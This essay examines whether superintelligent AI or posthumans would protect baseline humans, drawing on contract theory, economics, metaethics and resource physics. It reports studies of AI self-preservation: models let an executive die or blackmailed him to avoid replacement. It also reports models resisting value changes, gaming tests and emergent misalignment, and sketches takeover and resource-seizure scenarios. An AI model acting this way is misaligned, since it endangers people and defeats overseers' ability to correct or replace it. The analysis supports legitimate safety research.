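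Hume said that people plainly stand in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans had felt so superior to the native peoples of the Americas that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity, and that in many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery. Neither group was powerless. The stronger side only had to believe it could do as it liked, so humans might lose the protection of justice well before they became as helpless as Hume's creatures.

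A century earlier, in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes had started from the opposite situation, in which people are equal enough to need a truce because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. But a person whom nobody could resist would have no reason to make a truce and could rule everyone as he pleased, which is how Hobbes explained God's right to rule. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that nobody could harm or switch off would have no need of a truce with humans.

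David Gauthier gave a modern version of the theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Two people often do better if both keep an agreement than if both break it, but each does best by cheating while the other complies. Gauthier argued that a rational person would become someone who keeps agreements with others who do the same, because people can often tell who is trustworthy and will leave cheats out of agreements that would benefit them. This gives even someone without sympathy a reason to be moral, but only towards those who are worth cooperating with. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

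### What the theory leaves out

Many critics think that conclusion refutes the theory. A woman with a severe intellectual disability may never produce as much as her care costs, and she threatens nobody, but hardly anyone believes that she has no claim to justice. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that contract theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. In these theories, adults of roughly equal power bargain for their own advantage, and the rules they agree on protect only the bargainers.

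Nussbaum starts instead from what a creature needs to live with dignity. For humans, her list includes health, friendship, play and some control over one's surroundings. She thinks a just society owes each person a minimum of everything on the list, even if that person can give nothing back. She extends the idea to animals, based on what each species needs. A posthuman who agreed with her would think it owed humans a place to live even if they were no use to it.

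Contract theorists can reply that anyone might have a disabling accident tomorrow, so self-interested people would agree to look after the disabled as a kind of insurance. This argument works fairly well among humans, and it might even work for enhanced people if their enhancements could fail or their children could be born unenhanced. But an AI would have no such reason to protect humans, because no accident could turn it into a human.

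Nussbaum's objection seems right to me as far as justice goes, but it doesn't make anyone safer.

An agent that gives human welfare no weight will keep only the agreements that benefit it, regardless of its obligations. Humans would therefore have to rely on being useful to it. If they produced more than they consumed, the agent would lose nothing by keeping them alive, and one premise of the argument for by-product extinction would be false.

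### How the weaker party can gain from trade

Suppose that in one day an AI can write 1,000 programs or repair 10 machines, while a human can write one program or repair two machines. The AI is better at both jobs. But for each machine repaired, the AI writes 100 fewer programs, while the human writes only half a program less.

Both are better off if the AI gives the human 20 programs for each repair. The human can repair two machines and receive 40 programs, instead of the one she could have written. The AI gives up 40 programs, but it would have written 200 fewer if it had done the repairs itself.

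Economists call this comparative advantage. In David Ricardo's 1817 example, Portugal needed less labour than England to make both wine and cloth, but both countries still gained when each specialised. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) defends the idea by arguing that computing power is scarce, so machines will also have to specialise and leave people the work that needs judgement or physical presence.

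### When the wage does not buy food

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. An AI will not pay more for a job than it would cost to do the job itself. A person needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, or 2.3 kilowatt-hours. If a robot could do her day's work for the equivalent of half a kilowatt-hour, including the cost of the robot, the AI would pay her at most that much, and she would starve despite working full time. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts that there would always be something useful for humans to do, but argues that their welfare would have to depend on something else.

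Human help could also be worth less than nothing. In the discussion under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, one reader asks at what price you should let a toddler cook a dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Someone has to supervise the toddler and may have to throw the dinner away.

Even people who produce more than they consume could be living on land that would be worth more without them. Suppose a family's work brings an AI a profit of 10 a year, but solar panels on the family's farm would bring in 1,000. The AI gains by trading with them, but it would gain a hundred times as much by evicting them. "Why comparative advantage does not help horses" explains why Ricardo's theory does not rule this out. The countries in his theory can refuse to trade and live on their own, so neither will accept a deal that makes it worse off. If England had conquered Portugal, its ruler might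 still have divided the work efficiently, but the Portuguese would have had no guarantee against being made worse off.

Working horses could not refuse either. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reports that their number in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, as motor vehicles replaced them. He observes that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. For the United States, a reader of the post on horses gives rough totals of 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million today. The partial recovery owes much to people who enjoy riding and keep horses out of affection rather than for work.

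Maxwell Tabarrok met the comparison between people and horses so often that he answered it in *What About The Horses?* (2025). He gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses did, which also appear in the discussion of his earlier post *AGI will not make labor worthless*. First, engines replaced horses almost perfectly, while AIs and humans have different strengths. Second, people can use new technology to become more productive, as horses could not. Third, people will own the AIs, so they can spend the profits on things that other people make. The third reason may be the strongest while humans control the economy, but it no longer applies once AIs or posthumans own the machines and the land.

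### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade with Ants*, responds to the common argument that AIs probably wouldn't trade with humans, since humans don't trade with ants. She thinks the argument is mistaken about ants, which could do useful work that people can't force them to do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, and carrying glue to cracks that human hands can't reach.

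Grace estimates the cost of hiring ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so she guesses they might work for $5 worth of sugar. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at perhaps 70 grams a day, and a small cafeteria probably drops less than 50 grams of crumbs. By these figures, the ants would eat forty times the weight of the crumbs they cleared but would still be cheaper than a human cleaner at $35 an hour.

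She concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. Hobbes gave much the same reason for thinking that nobody can make a covenant with an animal. If we could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. The dam builders would probably have warned the squirrels if squirrels understood warnings. AIs can already talk to humans, so humans could at least agree to get out of the way.

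Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. A capable AI could also build something more useful than either. British coal mines kept canaries to detect poisonous gas until the 1980s, when electronic detectors replaced them. The canaries could still do the job, but the detectors did it better and didn't need feeding. Humans would likewise have to be more useful than anything an AI could make with the same land and energy. Being able to talk would help humans most if they had somewhere else to go, as ants asked to leave a house could move to the garden, but an AI that wanted the whole planet would leave them no such place.

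### Taxing people or replacing them

Thompson, in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, works out how patient an all-powerful AI would have to be before it taxed people instead of taking everything. Let *S* be what it gets by seizing everything now, *s* what it gets in each later period after people have lost their reason to work, and *T* what it could collect in every period by taxing them moderately. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be how much it values the next period compared with this one. It does better by taxing when

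*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the AI will tax people as long as *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects the AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He thinks the worst outcome requires an AI that is both short-sighted and immune to punishment, and people who cannot escape to a rival.

But the result assumes that *s* is smaller than *T*. If the AI could replace people with machines that produced 60 in each period, *s* would be 60, and no amount of patience would make taxation the better choice. A patient AI would gain more from replacing people than an impatient one, because it would give more weight to later periods.

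Thompson suggests people might bribe a self-sufficient AI to do less damage, but it is hard to see what they could offer. They would need something the AI wanted and could not more easily take or make for itself.

### Property rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs a legal stake in peace. They have in mind systems at least as capable as people, with goals of their own, that could do humans great harm but could not be sure of defeating them cheaply. They illustrate the danger with invented payoffs:

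| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people and AIs towards this outcome, because a company owns its AI and may switch it off or retrain it whenever it likes. Threatening to punish such an AI achieves little when it already expects to lose everything. A right not to be deleted would not help much, because humans would lose something by honouring it and the AI would doubt that they meant to.

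One proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because if either side broke it, no court would be left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract to exchange some computing time for a vaccine. In the proposal's model, each such deal gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

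Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict.

Salib and Goldstein's plan does not require anyone to decide whether AIs are conscious, which may make it easier to pass. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected limited public support for giving digital minds full civil rights, but the plan would grant much less, and it leaves open whether AIs should vote. Enhanced humans would presumably have property rights from birth, so the plan matters mainly for AIs and perhaps for uploads.

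### How long the peace would last

In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI would probably keep its earlier earnings and compare the gains from an attack only with the gains from future trade. Centuries of profitable trade would then not protect humans if their work was about to lose its value.

The model also leaves out the chance that trade will end. If every deal had one chance in a thousand of being the last, future deals would together be worth only about 3,000 on average, and attacking would have a higher payoff. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally mean only that more deals were needed, but at this level of risk no number would be enough. With millions of small contracts a day, the risk per deal could be far lower, so the result depends heavily on how long the AI expects to need people.

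That depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because people can live without chips. If it is short of energy, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that its best plan would be to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and make energy plentiful. But it could then build more chips, which would need more energy, so energy might become scarce again.

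Humans might also protect themselves by making war more damaging. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect to end up with 40% of the total on average, and both would prefer a peace that gave them more. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it would still accept a peace that left humans nearly 2%. That could be plenty to live on, but the AI could use its 98% to grow stronger and attack later. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt an AI far more than it hurt people.

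Salib and Goldstein recognise that property could help a moderately powerful AI reach the point where it no longer needed or feared humans. To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and deny them the rights to privacy and to copy themselves. These rules would work only while humans could enforce them. They reply that, without rights, conflict with such an AI is practically certain, so even a delay is worthwhile. That follows from the payoffs they assume, but if developers could keep an AI under control without giving it property, giving it property would add a danger.

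Humans might still live on rents and savings after their work lost all value. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs would come to depend on the property system and would not rob or kill humans, because doing so would undermine it. An AI that helped take property from obsolete humans might fear that newer AIs would treat it the same way.

The history of North America makes this less reassuring. Settlers respected one another's deeds and contracts while they took land from Native Americans, and their property system survived. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued that settlers tended to buy land by treaty while fighting was costly, and relied more on force once a standing army made fighting cheaper for them. AIs could similarly protect each other's property and exclude humans, especially if everyone could easily tell the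 two groups apart.

Peaceful habits can outlast the trade that produced them, though. In India's medieval trading ports, Hindus and Muslims each provided services that the other group could not easily replace. Saumitra Jha found in 2013 that these towns were about five times less prone to religious riots between 1850 and 1950 than other towns, even though Europeans had broken the Muslim merchants' hold on overseas trade about two centuries earlier. But the Hindus and Muslims in those towns could still hurt each other, and neither group could build a replacement for the other.

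## Whether more capable minds would care, and what present AI systems show

An agent that had no use for humans and nothing to fear from them might still spare them because it cared about them. Many people expect this of any very intelligent being because they think cruelty comes from not understanding what it does to its victims.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason to doubt that more capable minds would care about human welfare. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An AI could therefore plan better than any human and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

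The idea that a highly capable mind might not care about human welfare sounds strange partly because everyone we have met has roughly human motives. Bostrom observes that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains compared with the whole range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury and its young because it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these.

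Such an AI need not hold any moral view, such as that humans rank below it or that other minds would make better use of humans' land.

The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which are likely. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung relates it to reinforcement learning, in which developers choose what to reward and a system can become excellent at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have gone round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as their designers intended, and their goal became no more sensible as their skill increased. But Dung leaves open whether a simple reward could also produce the very wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

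### Whether a clever mind would drop a bad goal

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. Escaping would require general intelligence, which includes the human ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal.

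Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go-playing program. According to the usual story, it could realise that it would win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or by killing everyone, yet it apparently could not realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why its thinking should have this limit.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider all of these thoughts without accepting them. It would judge any other goal by its present one, because it has no other standard. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it would find that this led to fewer paperclips and keep its original goal.

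Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and offers to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips, a heap the size of a Swedish mountain, if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. The paperclip maker would agree, but it would do so for the sake of the paperclips.

Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but their argument requires that reflection to change those goals. They point out that humans revise their goals, but humans usually have many motives to begin with. For example, someone who gives up a career to look after a sick parent already loved the parent.

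*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) gives a better account of how reflection could matter. Nobody could specify in advance exactly what counts as a paperclip, including whether staples or clips 20 nanometres long qualify. If a paperclip must be able to hold paper, an AI that aims to make paperclips might have to leave some paper in the world, and perhaps someone to use it. As it learned more, it would have to work out what its goal meant by looking for the most coherent fit between its beliefs and its aims.

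Petersen thinks ethics could enter at this point, because a coherent plan requires an agent to cooperate with its own future selves, and he sees no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's. But coherence might make an AI's goal less crude without making it kind. An agent could cooperate with its future selves because they will want what it wants, and humans may not want the same thing. Petersen also cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly coherent.

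### If there are moral truths to discover

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow the true morality whether or not its designers wanted it to.

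Moral realism alone would not protect humans. Häggström points out that any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth and be moved to act by knowing it. The view that moral knowledge moves agents to act is called internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

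Dung also argues that internalism gives less reassurance than it seems to. An amoralist might write excellent papers on ethics but feel no inclination to behave well. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that the amoralist's statements about right and wrong are not sincere moral judgements. They would say the same about a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips. This would correct our description of the machine without preventing the deaths.

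Even if an AI found and followed the moral truth, people might not like that truth. Müller and Cannon concede that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically desirable, though they do not endorse it. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare*, Peter Singer said that a benevolent AI would take human interests into account but might sometimes put those of animals or AIs first. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) raises the possibility that a superintelligence's moral judgements would rest on abilities no human has and would be incomprehensible to most people. Humans would then find it very hard to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction.

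Häggström doubts that all the necessary views are true, but gives them some probability. That lowers the risk without removing it. He put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at around 10%.

### Understanding pain by feeling it

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that a mind that understood others completely enough could not be indifferent to them. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch or a pain when they see it happen to someone else. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) imagines "full-spectrum superintelligences" with a far more powerful form of this ability, who would understand your thoughts and feelings better than you do. He argues that they could not wantonly hurt you, even by neglect, because they would feel your pain as their own.

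One objection is that sociopaths know their victims suffer but don't care. Pearce answers that representing the formal properties of a mind is different from representing what its experiences feel like. He regards failing to grasp someone else's point of view as a gap in knowledge about the world, one that ordinary people also have.

This argument offers little reassurance about AI. Pearce believes that digital computers are not conscious, and he accepts that a mindless system could convert all the world's matter into something else without understanding what it was doing. When a blog reprinted the passage as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a reader, Gordon Worley, objected that humans feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and others, but an AI could predict people accurately by some other method. Another commenter replied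 that such an AI would not be full-spectrum, but agreed that it could still take over the world. So the argument shows at most that one type of superintelligence would be benevolent, and another type might emerge first.

Even beings that feel our pain might not protect us. They could stop the pain by looking away, by dulling their ability to feel it, or by painlessly killing whoever was suffering. Pearce himself thinks humanity is more likely to be destroyed by idealists than by misanthropes, since some people appalled by suffering might decide to end all life. He also finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form. It might instead rebuild each of us as a blissful angel, in which case baseline humans would disappear even though the superintelligence cared about them.

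### What posthumans would inherit

The orthogonality thesis gives much less reason to worry about posthumans, because they would start with human motives. Bostrom expects that a digital copy of a person might keep that person's motives even after being enhanced to superintelligence, though he warns that the copying or the later changes could easily corrupt them.

Posthumans might also inherit the habit of exclusion that Sparrow describes. Pearce thinks that hostility to other groups and species has a genetic basis, though only some conditions trigger it. Making posthumans more loving might not remove this hostility. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that Dutch men who had inhaled oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and babies, became more protective of their own group. In imaginary emergencies, they were less willing to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name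 than one with an Arab or German name. Other researchers have since questioned how reliable such nasal-spray experiments are, so the result is suggestive at best. But plenty of people are devoted to their families and heartless to strangers.

Posthumans could also edit their own feelings. Many nurses and aid workers would probably like to be less distressed by suffering they cannot prevent, and a treatment for this could be popular for decent reasons. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares changes in people's values to a walk. Two people who set off from the same place in different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. Some posthumans might become kinder than any human, while others might hardly recognise human concerns.

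### Whether moral concern keeps widening

Over the last three centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, given women the vote and passed laws against cruelty to animals. If people extend their concern as they become richer and better educated, then posthumans, or AIs that learned from us, might extend theirs to baseline humans.

Forethought considers this weak evidence. People naturally think that history has moved towards the right values, because they judge it by the values they got from it. Liberal values might also have spread for reasons that would not apply to posthumans, such as the economic success of the societies that held them. Greater wealth doesn't guarantee generosity either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes, but they give away about $50 billion.

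The biggest difficulty is that much of the progress came from the demands of the people who stood to benefit. Enslaved people rebelled, workers went on strike and women marched. Chickens can do none of these things, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, so the treatment of farmed animals has in some ways become worse since then.

Humans would be better able than chickens to protect their interests, because they can argue, plead and organise. But a strike works only if somebody needs the strikers' work, and a protest works mainly if it embarrasses or inconveniences the people in charge. Posthumans might listen if they had inherited a human sense of shame, but an AI would listen only if its goals gave it a reason to.

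### How language models value lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. The larger models' choices were highly consistent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

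They then estimated how the models weighed some lives against others. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. When asked directly, the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's. Larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, which is somewhat reassuring. But they were also more opposed to having their values changed, which is a concern if those values are wrong.

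Exchange rates like these can exaggerate a small preference. The researchers assumed that the value a model places on *N* lives in country *X* is

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *a* measures how much the number of lives matters and *b* how much the country does. If *a* is the same for two countries and their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power *d*/*a*. Take a difference *d* of 0.23. With *a* equal to 1, one life in the favoured country is worth about 1.26 in the other. With *a* equal to 0.1, it is worth ten. A rate of ten to one can therefore mean that a model strongly prefers one nationality, or that it hardly notices how many people are involved.

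The forced choice causes another problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that GPT-4o usually expressed no preference between lives in different countries when given that option, and that small changes in a question's presentation could change a model's apparent values. In October 2025, a pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium, applied the original method to newer models. Most still valued some races and nationalities far above others, but xAI's Grok 4 Fast treated them almost equally. If that is right, such biases depend on how a company trains its model and are not an inevitable result of making models larger.

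Even taken at face value, these results do not show indifference, because a model that would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life still gives the American lives some weight.

### How they treat AI-written text, animals and people in the way

Models may also disadvantage humans without comparing anyone's welfare. In *AI–AI bias*, Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, scientific papers and films using short descriptions, some written by people and some by a language model. GPT-4 preferred the version that GPT-4 had written for 89% of products, 78% of papers and 70% of films. Human judges chose the same versions 36%, 61% and 58% of the time, though these figures are rough because only 13 people took part. The models were not told who had written what, so their preference was probably for the style rather than for other AIs. People who wrote their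 own job applications could still lose out to applicants who used AI if a model chose between them.

Tests involving animals are more relevant because they show how a model treats beings less capable than humans. In 2025, Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues built AnimalHarmBench from 4,350 questions, many of them taken from Reddit, and found that leading models differed considerably in how much their answers risked encouraging harm to animals. Other language models scored the answers, so the results partly reflect how those models assess harm.

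In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models readily recognised statements that discriminated against animals but rarely condemned those statements. The models were more likely than people to save one human instead of several animals. But when a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to save the animal. The researchers tentatively suggest that models weigh mental capacity rather than species. In a world with minds far more capable than ours, that approach would put humans near the bottom.

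In all of these tests, models give an opinion or make a choice on paper. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues let models act inside a fictional company. In one, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models canceled it at least some of the time. The researchers acknowledged that the situation was extremely contrived, but the result still shows that a model that writes thoughtfully about ethics can let someone die when a goal is at stake.

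### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers try to prevent such behaviour by training, and the results depend heavily on the kind of training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained one of the company's older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misconduct then fell to almost nothing in a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Practising on cases similar to the test raised the score on that test but did not improve behaviour in separate audits.

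This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn something broader than a list of forbidden acts. It also shows that a good score can mislead, since the model trained for the test looked safer than it was.

Bad behaviour can spread just as easily from one task to others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a request for insecure code for a class. The original training had apparently taught the model, unintentionally, something about the character of whoever would write such code.

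Jack Lindsey gave a gloomier overall assessment in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. A statement of research priorities is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but this one comes from people who study the model's inner workings. It is also consistent with the May results, in which some methods generalized and others did not.

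*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that AI systems have no intrinsic reason to dominate or exterminate humans, and that developers can monitor a model and retrain it if it makes systematic mistakes. Both points are fair for today's chatbots. But AIs could cause human extinction as a by-product of pursuing other goals, without any wish to dominate, and retraining works only while people can still do it.

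If a model behaved well in all of 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a statistician could be about 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than one in 1,000 cases of the same kind. But nobody can draw a random sample of situations in which an AI controls the world's energy supply. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a model can act nicely 95% of the time for many different reasons, most of which would not lead it to treat people well once it had far more options. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In another of the Anthropic experiments, Claude Opus 4 could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested.

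Present results are therefore better evidence of how easily training can change a model's values than of what a superintelligence would value. They show that a system can learn to give human lives considerable weight, which counts against the idea that AI must be indifferent. They provide almost no evidence about posthumans, whose values would come from human lives and not from a company's training data.

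### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when they were far less capable than it was. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that trying to keep superintelligent AI submissive would fail because it would find ways round any restraint. He pointed to a baby controlling its mother as the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

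The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, who described the proposal in Arab News in 2026, hopes that such care might come naturally with intelligence, since the most intelligent people he meets are often among the kindest. But he says he is not using "intelligence" in its usual sense, and if his definition includes kindness, the observation proves little. Hinton does not assume that care comes with intelligence and wants people to build it in deliberately.

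Gorillas could not shape humans before humans surpassed them. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) points out that people can shape the mechanisms of AI before it surpasses them, and proposes giving it a sense of self and empathy instead of relying on human feedback to correct it. Neither proposal has a tested method. Hinton said he did not know how to do it technically, though he thought it essential to try.

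Caring about people in roughly the right way might not be enough. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI that counts all life forms almost equally as people and so builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. Another AI might preserve humans but edit them first, as people might edit the parasites out of nature. Maternal care is usually directed at one's own children, so an AI with a mother's instincts might regard its copies, rather than humans, as its babies.

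The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Good mothers want their children to become independent, but until then they decide where the children live, what they eat and which risks they may take. An AI that treated people this way might never stop making such decisions for them if they never caught up with it.

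## From indifference to extinction: habitat, resources and the price of sparing humans

If nobody finds a way to make AI care about people, human survival could depend on how large its projects become. An indifferent AI that kept expanding its projects would eventually change the air, land or sunlight that people need to live.

### Heat and land

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. They now use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which barely warms the planet. An industry using 100 times as much would add about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and would eventually make the Earth about 3°C warmer. At 10,000 times today's energy use, industry would release more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the average temperature would rise by about 70°C even if the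 greenhouse effect stayed the same. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach 100 times today's level in under seven years and 10,000 times in under fourteen.

These figures apply to energy from nuclear reactors or from power stations in space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land. Panels with an efficiency of 20% would have to cover every continent to supply about 275 times today's energy use. That would leave no farmland, so an AI that used solar panels to avoid overheating people could still starve them.

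Some people would survive the heating at first. A rise of 10°C would make much of the tropics deadly, but people could still farm in northern Canada and Siberia. Everyone would die only if the growth continued. An indifferent AI would have no reason to stop until the heat damaged its machines, which can tolerate much higher temperatures than wheat.

Organisms with no intelligence or goals can also cause extinctions as a by-product of their spread. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread across the land and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to cause a mass extinction of about three-quarters of all species. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who work on AI and neuroscience, used this example in Noema magazine in 2023 to argue that intelligence is not what leads one species to destroy another.

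Richards and his co-authors think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and buildings, so a superintelligence would presumably try to preserve humanity, much as people need to preserve the plants that make oxygen. It could do without humans only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, making chips and building power stations. They expect this to take a long time, partly because robots improve more slowly than software, and they think each step would give people a chance to intervene.

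A chance to intervene helps only if people take it, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to automate all of those steps. The software might also improve very quickly. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano writes that once AI research is fully automated, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade or so. But an AI would also need physical work such as mining, which better algorithms alone can't do, so it could still depend on people for some time after becoming far more intelligent than them.

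### Burning the living world

Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need not hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Soares extends this idea in *But why would the AI kill us?*, suggesting that an AI could burn plants and animals for fuel to expand a little faster. He recalls that burning the life on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there, but says he has not checked the calculation for years.

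His figure is roughly right for land. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that land plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter. At 18 megajoules per kilogram, that is about 110 megajoules for each square metre of land. An average square metre of ground receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight a day, so the plants store the equivalent of about seven days of sunlight. The figure would be 30 days or more in a rainforest and close to zero in the open ocean.

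All living things together hold about 2 × 10²² joules, about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 32 hours. Human bodies account for about 20 seconds of that. An AI that could already capture all that sunlight would therefore gain little energy by burning living things.

The fuel would be more useful to an AI whose industry was no bigger than ours, since it would last about 30 years at today's rate of use. But known reserves of coal, oil and gas hold about twice as much energy and are much easier to collect than all living things. Even a small gain would be enough for Soares's argument. He points out that a completely indifferent AI would take both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's, as long as collecting each yielded more energy than it used.

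### Taking the sunlight

The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI could capture the rest by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), but Soares expects that this would freeze the Earth.

The Earth might stay warm, however, because machines must release the energy they use as heat. If the collectors orbited closer to the Sun than the Earth does and radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power as before, but as infrared instead of visible light. Plants cannot grow in infrared, so people would starve.

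Some people could survive for a while by growing crops under lamps. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food and lamps turn half of their electricity into light, each person needs 20 kilowatts of electricity. A large nuclear reactor could then feed about 50,000 people, but feeding everyone would take eight times the world's present energy use.

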